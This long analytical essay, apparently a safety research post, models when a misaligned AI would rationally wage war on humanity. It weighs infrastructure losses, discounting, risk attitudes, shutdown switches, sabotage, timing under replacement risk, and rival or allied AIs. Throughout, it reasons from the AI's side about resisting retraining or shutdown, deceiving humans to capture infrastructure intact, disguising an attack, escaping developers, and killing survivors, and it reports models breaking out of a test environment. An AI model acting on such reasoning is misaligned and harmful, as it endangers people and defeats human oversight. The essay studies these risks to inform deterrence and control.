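The conquerors in these studies also took only part of the world. Other states could still impose sanctions, supply missing parts or take in refugees. An AI that defeated all of humanity at once would face outside pressure only from other AIs, if there were any.

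Conquest may be riskier for an AI than the historical record suggests, at least in one respect. Most conquerors had a home territory away from the fighting and could survive a defeat abroad, as Saddam Hussein's government did when it lost Kuwait. An AI whose data centers and power stations were in the countries it was attacking would have nowhere to retreat to, and the fighting would take place around the machines it needed to keep running.

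## What would fighting destroy that the AI wants to keep?

An AI without human workers would still need chips, electricity, cooling, networks, robots and data. A war could damage all of these. The AI could protect some by making copies, but others would take years to rebuild.

| What the AI needs | What could damage it | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that hold what a trained AI has learned) | Loss of every drive with a copy | Very easy if one copy survives |
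| Other stored data | Loss of the only site that holds it | Easy with a backup, often impossible without one |
| AI chips | Blast, fire, water, overheating | Easy only while chip plants are running |
| Chip plants | Blast, dust, power cuts, loss of a key supplier | Years |
| Electricity | Strikes on power stations, substations or fuel supplies | Days for a cut line, years for a large power station |
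| Cooling | Broken pumps or pipes, loss of water or power | Days to months, if spare parts exist |
| Networks | Cut cables, wrecked switching equipment | Days to weeks |
| Robots | Combat, wear, lack of spare parts | Easy while robot factories survive |

An AI's weights are the easiest item to protect. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An AI could put copies on every continent before a war, and humans would have trouble finding them all. But the weights are useless without chips to run them, and chips wear out.

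AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. If an AI's chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, it loses a sixth of them in each year without production, or half in three years. The chips might last considerably longer if they are run cooler and less hard.

Repairs would also have to happen in many places at once. In his debate with Cotra, Lee cited replacing fiber-optic cable on telephone poles and fixing a problem at a particular mine in Chile. An AI would need working robots near each break and factories that could repair the robots.

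### Data centers in the Iran war

The best recent evidence on how data centers fare in a war comes from the Persian Gulf. In early March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes disrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

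Besides the blast damage, AWS lost power at the sites, and water from fire suppression ruined some equipment. Bahrain was attacked again in the following weeks, and the last reported strike was in early April (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

Estimates of the repair time kept growing. At the end of April, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery would likely take nearly half a year. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was replacing the damaged infrastructure but had given no completion date.

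Most customers had resumed operations in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. That precaution failed here because the strikes damaged several sites in the same region, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. An AI planning a war would still lose the buildings, though it would presumably keep distant copies of anything it valued and so lose little data.

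Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle to repair. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. At that rate, the $6 billion data center campus it had just announced in Louisiana would cost about ten days of spending. But the damaged sites were a small part of Amazon's network, so it could move work elsewhere. A war against humanity would probably damage many regions at once and leave less spare capacity.

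### Chip plants and power stations

Chip plants are harder to replace than data centers, and there are fewer of them. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips (Klingler-Vidra, 2026, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*), and most of its plants are in Taiwan. TSMC's share of the wider market for *foundries*, which make chips that other companies design, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*).

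Destroying these plants would therefore stop most of the supply of chips that a growing AI needs. Other manufacturers could not easily replace the lost chips, because advanced plants have no idle capacity. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to outgrow TSMC's production within a year or two even in peacetime.

Lee's warning that chip plants might take decades to restart without their staff would not apply directly to a self-sufficient AI, which already knows how to run them and can back up that knowledge. Its difficulty would be physical, because each step in making advanced chips depends on a few key producers in different parts of the world. Wrecking one supplier could stop plants that the fighting never reached.

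Power grids are easier to keep partly working. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations since 2022, and Ukraine has kept much of the country supplied by repairing lines, rerouting and rationing electricity, and importing some from its neighbors. Large transformers and power stations take much longer to replace than lines because manufacturers usually build them to order. An AI could also ration electricity by running fewer copies of itself or shutting down less urgent work, which would slow its thinking and building but allow it to survive.

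### Combat damage, scorched earth and weapons

How much a war destroys depends partly on whether the other side fights back. In their basic game, Salib and Goldstein give humans and AIs a combined 6,000 points if neither attacks, 5,000 if only one does, and 2,000 if both do. The numbers are illustrative, but they reflect the assumption that war destroys more when both sides have prepared for it. An AI that won by surprise would avoid most of the combat damage.

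Humans who were losing could also use *scorched earth* tactics, deliberately destroying anything useful to an advancing enemy. When Iraq burned Kuwaiti oil wells, crews needed until November 1991, more than eight months after the war ended, to put out the last fire. Chip plants could be more vulnerable than oil fields because there are few of them, and dust or chemical contamination alone can stop production.

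Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, combat would destroy 10 of them, and scorched earth would destroy another 30. An AI with a 95% chance of winning would expect 57 points from war, compared with 85.5 without scorched earth. A believable threat of scorched earth could therefore give humans a good deal of leverage.

Whether the AI believed the threat would depend on what humans expected to happen to them after defeat. If they expected to survive, they would need the power stations too, and the AI could offer them better treatment for handing over the equipment intact. Neither reason to spare it would apply if they expected to die. An AI that wanted to capture working infrastructure would therefore do better to convince people that it would let them live.

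Automation makes a scorched-earth strategy harder to carry out. People who run a power station can wreck it from inside, but once robots run it, humans have to use missiles, drones or cyberattacks to destroy it. An AI that struck first could target those weapons.

Diverting chips, metal and energy to weapons also has an opportunity cost, but the AI bears much of it before the war starts. Once it has built an army, those resources are spent whether or not it attacks, so they no longer give it a reason to hold back. An AI might also keep weapons under a settlement to make sure humans honored it, so only the extra weapons it would need for an attack count as a cost of choosing war.

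### Why the loss is mostly delay

If some of the AI's industry survives and can still grow, it will eventually get back to its earlier size. Suppose the industry doubles every T years and a war destroys a fraction f of it. The time needed to regrow is

T × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

Losing half of its economy sets an AI back by one doubling time, losing 90% by about 3.3 doubling times, and losing 99% by about 6.6. If the economy doubles every two years, those setbacks are about 2, 6.6 and 13.3 years. Destroying 99% of a fast-growing economy therefore harms its owner less than it first appears to.

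The formula assumes that what survives can grow at the old rate. If the war destroys the only plant that makes an essential part and rebuilding it takes four years, growth may stop for four years even if everything else is intact. In the worst case, the AI's remaining chips would wear out before it could make new ones. It would then no longer be self-sufficient, and the damage would be permanent. An AI that planned carefully would probably stockpile chips and spare parts to prevent this.

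The delay from war also has to be compared with the delay under a settlement. If war would set the AI back seven years and human restrictions on building would slow it by five, war would delay it by only two more years. If the restrictions would slow it by ten, war would be the faster choice. Humans could make war less attractive by letting the AI expand more quickly in peacetime, though this would also make it stronger.

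### Is fifty years a rounding error?

An AI that could eventually use the resources of space might regard even fifty years of rebuilding as negligible. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that physical losses would deter it. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives figures that can be used to check whether such a delay would be negligible.

Earth's industry is tiny compared with what is available in the solar system alone. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 33 trillion times as much. An AI that expected to capture a large part of the Sun's output would lose little if every power station on Earth were destroyed, apart from the time it took to start again.

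Delay permanently reduces the number of galaxies an AI could reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Each year, some distant galaxies get so far from Earth that even a signal sent at the speed of light could never reach them. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three slip out of reach each year. The volume of the reachable region shrinks by about one part in five billion a year.

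One year of delay therefore puts about 0.00000002% of the reachable universe out of reach, ten years about 0.0000002%, and fifty years about 0.000001% (one part in 100 million, or some 150 galaxies). The proportions are nearly the same for any spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that the limits on what can be reached may not hold if the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating.

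The objection is correct for an AI that valued every galaxy equally and did not care when it got them. Such an AI would accept fifty years of rebuilding to raise its chance of getting everything else by just over one in 100 million. An extra one-in-a-million risk of losing the war would therefore matter to it about a hundred times as much as the rebuilding.

The result changes if the AI discounts the future. At a yearly discount rate r, receiving everything D years late reduces its present value by

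1 − 1/(1 + r)^D.

| Delay | Loss at 0.1% a year | Loss at 1% a year | Loss at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 10 years | 1% | 9.5% | 38.6% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 39.2% | 91.3% |

If the AI discounts future resources by even 0.1% a year, a fifty-year delay loses millions of times more value through discounting than through the loss of galaxies. Discounting also lowers the value of distant resources. At 1% a year, resources that arrive in 500 years are worth less than 1% of the same resources today, and galaxies millions of light-years away are worth practically nothing. The AI would therefore care mainly about Earth and its surroundings over the next few centuries, where a war would do its damage.

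Nobody knows whether a future AI would discount in this way. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, which suggests a low discount rate, while fast growth would make it less willing to wait. But if its growth will eventually reach a ceiling, a delay only means it reaches the same ceiling later.

An AI with goals limited to Earth may lose more from a delay than one that could use other galaxies, depending on how long it expects to pursue its goals. If it could use Earth for another billion years, a fifty-year delay would take up one part in 20 million of that time, which is negligible. If it wanted to finish something within 200 years, the same delay would take up a quarter of its time. Such an AI might also care about things it could never rebuild, such as living species or the only copy of an archive.

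Even a patient AI can lose a lot from delay if it has rivals. Suppose two AIs of equal size both double their industry every year, and one loses three years of growth to a war. The other is then eight times as large and may be able to claim resources that the first had expected to get. If it shut the first AI out of space altogether, the first would lose many more galaxies than a three-year delay alone would put out of reach.

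An AI therefore loses little from delay if it is patient, wants resources far beyond Earth and has no serious competitors. If any one of these assumptions changes, a negligible loss can become a large one, although humans would find it hard to verify an AI's goals before a war.

### How the losses could shrink

Physical losses would be largest while the AI's industry was concentrated in a few exposed places. If 90% of its chip production were on one island and a war destroyed that production, an industry that doubled every two years would need 6.6 years to recover. If production were spread evenly over ten sites and the war destroyed one, recovery would take less than four months.

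Advanced chipmaking is becoming less concentrated in Taiwan, but slowly. Van Gerven cites a forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall from 68% to 60% in 2027 while the US share rose from 12% to 17% (*Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*). The forecast's "advanced" category is broad and includes some older designs. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market in early 2026, before Taiwan's TSMC (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*).

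Sites can also become harder to destroy. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying a data center protects it from drones, but an attacker could still target the power, cooling and network connections it needs from outside.

Governments and companies have their own reasons to disperse and protect this equipment, including earthquakes, shortages and wars with each other. The amount an AI would lose in a war might therefore shrink each year without the AI doing anything suspicious. If an AI gained control of a country's data centers, the measures that protect them from foreign enemies would also protect them from that country.

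New technology could reduce the losses further. Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run on microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI with such hardware would have no scarce chip plants to lose. Factories and power supplies in space would have a similar effect, because they could keep growing during a war on Earth. Both technologies are speculative, and neither is necessary for self-sufficiency, so an AI could stop needing human workers long before it stopped being vulnerable to physical damage.

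During that period, patience could make an AI less likely to attack immediately. If it waited ten years to disperse its factories, it would lose only one part in 500 million of the reachable universe, and it would then have less to lose from fighting. But it would wait only if it expected to be at least as strong at the end. If it thought humans might shut it down or replace it before then, it might accept the heavier losses of an early war.

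## How much should a small risk of defeat or sabotage weigh?

An AI that wins a destructive war can rebuild, so the damage mostly delays it. If it loses, it may never be able to rebuild, because humans would probably shut it down, retrain it to pursue other goals or replace it with a different system. Any of these would deprive it of nearly everything it could have gained.

Retraining can be as bad for the AI as destruction. If humans took an AI that wanted to find prime numbers and retrained it to design medicines, the same machines would keep running but would find no more primes. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that systems with goals tend to protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification, unless their designers counteract the tendency.

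For a patient AI that wants the resources of other galaxies, even a tiny chance of defeat outweighs decades of rebuilding.

### Attitudes to risk

How much an AI would give up to avoid a risk of defeat depends on how it values extra resources. Suppose 100 units of resources are in dispute and war would destroy one of them. An AI with a 90% chance of winning gets 99 units if it wins and nothing if it loses. If it values resources linearly, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, war is worth 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 units to it. It will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much, so humans can keep up to 10.9.

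Another AI might care more about its first units than its later ones, perhaps because the first ones would let it finish its most important projects. Economists use a number called *utility* to represent how much an agent values an outcome, and this AI's utility rises more slowly than its resources. If its utility is the square root of its units, winning gives it a utility of √99, or about 9.95, and war gives it an average utility of 0.9 × 9.95, or about 8.955. A settlement of 80.2 units has the same utility, because 8.955² is about 80.2. Humans can now keep up to 19.8 units, even though the AI is as strong as before.

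| What the AI values (90% chance of winning 99 units) | Least it would accept | Most humans can keep, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Later units more than early ones (utility is the square of its units) | 93.9 | 6.1 |
| Every unit equally | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| Early units more than later ones (utility is the square root) | 80.2 | 19.8 |
| Getting 20 units, and nothing beyond that | 20 | 80 |

The square-root AI's caution helps humans less as the AI gets stronger. The least it would accept is p² × 99, and when p is close to 1, p² falls short of 1 by about twice as much as p does. The AI therefore gives a small risk of defeat about twice the weight that a linear AI would. At a 99.9% chance of winning, this leaves humans only about 0.1 units more than a linear AI would leave them.

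### Goals that are easy to satisfy

The AI in the last row of the table has the most to lose by going to war. It needs 20 units and has no use for more, so winning all 99 would be no better for it than a settlement of 20. War would only add a chance of ending up with nothing. The AI would prefer the settlement, which could leave humans with 80 units, even if its chance of winning were 99.9%. The cap of (1 − p) + a does not apply here, because it assumes that the AI values every unit equally.

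But the settlement has to be reliable. If the AI thinks that humans are 95% likely to honor the deal and that it is 99% likely to win a war, fighting is the safer way to get its 20 units. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking its work and making spares. That makes sense only if takeover carries almost no risk. If a failed attempt would probably lead humans to destroy the paperclip, the AI would do better not to try.

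A limited goal can also make an AI harder to satisfy. If it needed at least 95 units to complete a single huge project, a settlement of 94 would be useless to it, so it would rather fight for a 90% chance of success.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that an AI's choice between cooperation and aggression depends on how much it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Shulman suggests that developers who cannot make AI reliably safe might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to meet, or by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression. In the example, 20 units close that gap completely for the easily satisfied AI, while a linear AI would still require 89.1 units to cooperate. The first proposal works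 only if developers who cannot make an AI safe can still limit its demands.

### When would an AI attempt a takeover?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a framework for when an AI would rationally try to take over the world. The AI must be able to make and carry out long plans and know enough to consider takeover as an option. Its goals must concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then be useful. An AI that only cares about fetching coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that took a week.

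Takeover must also look better to the AI than its alternatives. In Carlsmith's framework, this depends on the chance of success, how much the AI wants what it would gain, how bad failure would be, how good its best peaceful option is, and how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

Leave the objections aside for a moment, and let W be the value of winning, F the value of failing and A the value of the best peaceful alternative. An attempt is worthwhile when

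p > (A − F)/(W − F).

With W = 99 units and F = 0, the chance of success that the AI needs depends heavily on what it expects to get in peace:

| Units the AI expects in peace | Chance needed, linear utility | Chance needed, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 31.8% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 71.1% |
| 90 | 90.9% | 95.3% |

An AI that expects almost nothing from peace would attack even when it would probably lose. Salib and Goldstein argue similarly that legal penalties would do little to deter an AI that already expects its developer to switch it off. They think an AI could reasonably expect this today, because a company would find a replacement that shares 80% of its goals more useful than an existing system that shares 40%, and the law lets the company make the switch.

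The number of ways an AI could take over matters too. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about AI relies heavily on the premise that AI could take over very easily and by many routes. If that premise is true, training an AI not to lie may only lead it to choose a plan that needs no lies. If there are only a few workable routes, and all of them involve hacking or deceiving people, even fairly crude training against those acts might be enough to make the AI decide against trying.

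Having several routes also raises the AI's chance of success, provided it can survive a failure. If it has two independent plans that each have a 70% chance of working, and it can try the second after the first fails, its overall chance of success is 91%. But the failed attempt would warn humans, who might shut the AI down before it could try again.

A dominant AI has a high chance of success by definition, so the framework is more reassuring about weaker systems. Carlsmith accepts that extremely powerful AI may be the main danger in the end, but he thinks the incentives of earlier systems still matter because those systems could help humans prepare for the stronger ones.

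### The argument from biology

Some writers expect even very powerful AI to show restraint, because animals usually avoid fights that could injure them. Red deer stags, for example, roar and walk side by side to judge each other's strength, and the weaker one often leaves without fighting.

The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this restraint with a game. Two animals compete for food worth V. If both fight, one gets the food and the other loses C through injury. When C is larger than V, animals that always fight do badly once they become common, because they keep meeting each other. The share of fighters settles at V/C. If V is 20 and C is 100, one animal in five will be a fighter.

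People who apply this argument to AI point out that restraint also occurs between very unequal species. Humans could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimmers find it easier to go to another beach. A weak group that faces destruction may also fight desperately, so an attacker could lose more by wiping it out than by leaving it alone. Greater power would make it easier for an AI to eliminate humans but also to find what it wanted elsewhere, so its strength alone doesn't determine which it would choose.

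The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a stag that breaks a leg will probably die, whereas an AI with copies in many places could lose a data center and carry on. The biological argument applies only to dangers that threaten the AI as a whole. It also gives a side that cannot do serious harm little reason to expect restraint. Predators regularly kill prey that cannot injure them, and humans have driven many species to extinction just by clearing the land they lived on.

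### Halting an AI on its developer's computers

The chance of defeat depends on where the AI is running. Developers can stop their own systems quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping its most advanced models in isolated environments during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the central system fails, so an AI could not free itself just by disabling it. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models and that the company has separate arrangements for taking released models offline.

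Those 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the switch. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. The pause shows that developers will halt their systems after a serious incident, but a switch cannot prevent harm that nobody has noticed yet or stop copies running on other people's computers.

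*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers, who are researchers at METR, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or training. In the bargaining model, this means that p is still low, but for a reason that will become less reassuring as AI improves.

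That may not take long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research.

### Defeating an AI that has spread

An AI that had copied itself around the world would be much harder to stop. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do about one at short notice and without help from other countries. The paper, from the research organization RAND, assumes an AI that may be able to survive without human maintainers. Vermeer's verdicts on three options are mostly discouraging:

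| Option | Feasibility | Harm to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics on the ground | Highly uncertain, and there is no practical way to find out in advance | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| A global internet shutdown | Very difficult and probably incomplete; would contain the AI at best | Severe disruption of essential services |
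| Specialized AI that takes computing power from the rogue AI or hunts it down | Speculative, but more likely to work than the other two | Less damage to infrastructure, but humans might lose control of the new AI as well |

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis, but he puts the most weight on preventing one. He does not estimate who would win a war, and he leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centers, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He also considers only what one country could do in a hurry, so a prepared group of countries might have a better chance.

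Collateral damage would limit the usefulness of these options as threats. Vermeer points out that a nuclear pulse could backfire if the AI recovered faster than humans, because humans would need their own computers and electricity to keep fighting. Such a threat would raise the human share in a settlement only if carrying it out would improve humans' chance of winning or destroy things the AI wants.

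Humans might also lose time working out who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was one of their main needs. An AI that could make its attack look like the work of a hostile government might delay or misdirect the response.

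The AI might struggle to tell a 99.9% chance of winning from a 97% chance, because it would be attempting something nobody had done before, could not rehearse under real conditions, and might not know its opponents' full plans. For an AI that values every unit of the prize equally, the difference is worth about 3% of the whole prize, which could easily exceed the value of the equipment it expected to lose.

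### Sabotage before, during and after a war

Before a war, humans could build independent ways to disable equipment that an AI would need. These safeguards could deter the AI even if it found some of them, because it could not be sure that it had found them all. But humans would have to let the AI know that hidden safeguards might exist. Otherwise it would attack with too much confidence, and the safeguards could help to defeat it but would not have prevented the war.

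During a war, people could cut off the AI's power, communications or spare parts. Such sabotage matters most while the AI is still vulnerable. Losing a tenth of its computing power for a week might decide the outcome if it happened in the first days of the fighting, but would matter little a year later.

After a war, survivors could go on causing damage for decades. Most of it would only slow the AI down, but some might threaten its control. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning, followed by a 0.1% chance each year that survivors overturn its victory. Over fifty years, the yearly risks add up to almost 5%, which is more than the 1% risk of losing the war, and the AI's chance of success falls to about 94%. The AI could reduce this danger by watching the survivors closely or treating them well, but also by killing them.

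An AI's goals determine which kinds of sabotage it would take seriously. One that needs only 20 of the 100 units could tolerate losing several power stations, but it would care about even a small chance that survivors could shut it down. An AI that wants as much as possible would care about both.

### Attacking now or waiting

If an AI expects to grow stronger, it can reduce its risk of defeat by waiting. Suppose its chance of winning is 90% now and will be 99% in a year. Let r be the chance that humans replace it in the meantime, leaving it with nothing. Waiting gives it an overall chance of (1 − r) × 0.99, so waiting is better as long as

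r < 1 − 0.9/0.99,

which is about 9%.

| Chance of winning now | Chance in a year | Replacement risk above which attacking now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

The stronger the AI already is, the less it gains by waiting, and the smaller the threat of replacement needed to make it strike. Risk aversion doesn't affect this choice. Both plans end in either victory or nothing, so even a cautious AI picks the one more likely to succeed. Impatience lowers the threshold for striking. If the AI discounts the future by 5% a year, the threshold falls from 9% to about 4.5%, and at 10% a year the AI gains nothing by waiting.

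Developers now tend to replace their leading models within months, so the chance of replacement over a year could be far above 9%. How much the AI would lose by being replaced depends on whether the new system would share its goals. If the successor would achieve half of what the old AI wanted, and would be just as likely to win, the threshold doubles to about 18%.

An early misaligned AI might be unable to ensure that its successor shared its goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a model that decides it would be too risky to design its own successor and flees from its developers. Escape could reduce the pressure to attack, because an AI with a safe copy elsewhere has less to fear from replacement and can wait. If humans learned that the copy existed, though, they would probably hunt for it, and the AI would again have a reason to act quickly.

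Fear of replacement can also make an AI take a risk that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose an AI holds 30 units in peace and has only a 20% chance of winning a war for 99. War yields 19.8 units on average, so an AI that values resources linearly and does not expect to be replaced will not fight. Once it believes there is more than a 34% chance that humans will replace it, its 30 units are worth less than 19.8 on average, and war becomes the better choice. An AI with square-root utility would not fight until the chance of replacement reached about 64%.

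A legal right not to be switched off would directly address an AI's fear of shutdown. Salib and Goldstein doubt it would work, because humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI became more capable. If humans expected an AI's chance of winning a conflict to rise from 90% to 99%, they would have a reason to shut it down early, and an AI that understood this would take the threat of replacement more seriously.

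## Would rival AIs or allies of humanity make an attacker pay?

An AI thinking of attacking humans also has to consider parties not yet involved, such as other AIs or a government with its own advanced AI. An AI loyal to humans could defend them. A rival that cares nothing for humans could join the war to stop the attacker from becoming too strong. A rival could also wait until the war had weakened the attacker and then strike.

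An outside AI's motive affects when it intervenes. An AI loyal to humans would try to stop the attack from the start, and a rival that fears the attacker needs to act before the conquest is complete. An opportunist does best by letting the fighting go on, so it may intervene when most humans are already dead. It protects humans only if the attacker expects it to strike and therefore decides not to attack.

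### A rival that waits

Suppose the attacker has a strength of 60 units and its only rival has 50, counting everything that each could use in a war. Conquering humans uses up 15 units, which leaves the attacker with 45. The rival's best moment to strike is then, before the attacker can use the property it has captured. Once in use, that property adds 5 units, which only brings the attacker level with the rival. The attacker has therefore lost its lead, although the rival has done nothing.

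A simple way to turn strength into a chance of winning is to divide each side's strength by the total:

| Rival's strength | Cost of conquest | Gain from conquest | Attacker's strength, before and after | Attacker's chance against the rival, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 60, then 50 | 54.5%, then 50% |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 60, then 50 | 75%, then 71.4% |
| 50 | 3 | 5 | 60, then 62 | 54.5%, then 55.4% |
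| 50 | 15 | 30 | 60, then 75 | 54.5%, then 60% |

The loss in the first row looks modest because the weaker side has a good chance of winning under this formula. If the stronger side nearly always won, the same conquest would reduce a safe lead to even odds.

In the last row, humans own so much that conquering them makes the attacker stronger. The rival then no longer deters the attacker but gives it a reason to hurry, because if the attacker held back, the rival could conquer humans with the same losses, rise from 50 to 65 and overtake it. Such competition therefore protects humans only while conquering them uses up more strength than it yields. Captured land and energy might eventually make up for almost any losses, so much depends on whether the rival could strike before then.

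### Allies who are loyal to humans

A loyal AI would fight for humans without wanting anything in return. Suppose humans alone have a strength of 5 against the attacker's 60. By the same formula, the attacker has about a 92% chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100 points and the attacker would lose 10 points by fighting, humans can keep at most about 18 points in a settlement. Adding a loyal AI with a strength of 30 lowers the attacker's chance to about 63% and raises the humans' maximum to about 47 points.

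Humans may not know whether an AI is loyal. If this one were equally likely to side with them or with the attacker, the attacker's overall chance of winning would be about 79%, and humans could hold up to 31 points. In this example, an ally that might defect is still better than none, provided the attacker is as unsure of its loyalty as humans are. An attacker that knew the ally would defect would have a 95% chance of winning, and humans could hold only about 15 points, less than with no ally.

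Several allies could also be disloyal for the same reason. AI companies use similar training methods and data, so a flaw that gives one system the wrong goals may give them to others. Ten copies of one model add fighting strength, but if one is disloyal, the others probably are too.

### Fighting the winner or joining it

A rival AI with no loyalty to humans can choose among several policies that political scientists have studied in states. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models' foreign policy advice, defines the main ones. *Balancing* means building up one's own capabilities or joining an alliance in response to a rising power. *Bandwagoning* means siding with the strong or aggressive power. *Buck-passing* means leaving others to bear the burden of opposing that power.

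The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance, or ally with others, against threats more than against strength alone. A state looks threatening if it is strong, close, well equipped for attack and seems aggressive. Weak states are more likely to bandwagon, or side with the threatening state, especially if they have no useful allies. An AI that had just attacked humans would look aggressive, and distance would offer little protection against its cyberattacks. Both would encourage rivals to balance against it if they were strong enough to make a difference.

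The attacker might offer a rival a share of the captured property for staying out of the war. But the attacker could break that promise after winning, and the more it gained from its victory, the less the rival could do about it. Accepting the offer is safer for a rival that could still defend itself after the conquest, or that has some way to enforce the deal.

Buck-passing, where each rival leaves the fighting to another, depends on whether one rival could stop the attacker alone. Suppose two rivals face an attacker with a strength of 60, and the stronger side always wins. If each rival has a strength of 65, either could win alone, and each would prefer that the other fight. If each has only 35, they can win only by combining their strength to reach 70, so each has to trust the other to join the fight.

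They also have to act in time. If conquering humans would raise the attacker from 60 to 75, the two rivals could beat it beforehand but not afterward. A war that lasted months would give them time to notice the danger and agree on a response, but one that ended in a few days might not.

### Fleeing to a rival

Humans might benefit from competition between AIs even if the AIs never fought each other. In one version of Thompson's model, each AI can take anything in its own territory but nothing from its equally strong neighbors. People who lose everything can move part of their zinc production to a neighbor's territory. The local AI can avoid this by *skimming*, taking little enough that people would rather stay.

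The threat to leave works only if people would be better off elsewhere. Thompson assumes the neighbor would take less from them, and suggests it might need less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing. He also assumes that if the local AI ever takes everything, people leave and never return.

The AI skims under the same condition that led the ruler to tax, δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is its patience. Suppose it would get 100 by taking everything at once (S) or 30 per period by skimming (T). If people could not leave, and the AI could still collect 25 per period after robbing them (s), it would skim only if δ were at least 0.93. If they could leave, and their departure cut s to 5, a δ of 0.74 would be enough.

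This protection weakens if human labor is worthless. When machines do the mining, zinc production continues after the people have gone. If s were 29 instead of 5, the AI would need a δ of almost 0.99 to hold back. It might even benefit from residents leaving, since that could clear land it wanted. The neighbor would have no selfish reason to admit people who brought nothing and needed food and space.

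People could still take movable property with them, such as chips, robots and refined metals, but they would have to leave behind their land, mines and power stations. If they owned 100 units of property and could move 15, they could threaten to take away only those 15. The local AI could also seize the movable property before they left if it saw them packing.

A neighbor that wanted refugees' future work would have reason to keep treating them well, but if they brought chips, it could seize the chips and run them just as well without the refugees. The refugees might keep some leverage by handing over their property in installments, or by locking the chips to stop working unless a code was regularly renewed. Otherwise they would depend on the neighbor's benevolence or its wish to attract more refugees.

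Thompson accepts that people have no exit if the AIs collude or if one AI is far stronger than its rivals. The likelihood of those conditions is disputed.

### Is power too dispersed for a takeover?

One argument against expecting an AI takeover is that a single agent rarely holds enough power to attempt one. Wealth, military strength and business revenue are very unequally distributed, but usually no single person, country or company has more than about 80% of the total. If power among AIs followed the same pattern, an AI that tried to conquer the world would have to fight others of comparable strength. It could probably get more of what it wanted by trading and working within a system of laws.

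People who make this argument accept that AIs could learn to act together. They expect this ability to improve gradually, so humans would see power becoming concentrated and have time to respond. But people can notice a danger and still fail to act on it, as has often happened with climate change.

Dividing power among AIs could protect them from each other without protecting humans from any of them. No country controls most of humanity, yet humans as a group have almost complete power over other large animals. European states fought each other for centuries while they conquered much of Africa, Asia and the Americas. Their rivalry sometimes let local rulers play one power against another, but it did not prevent colonization.

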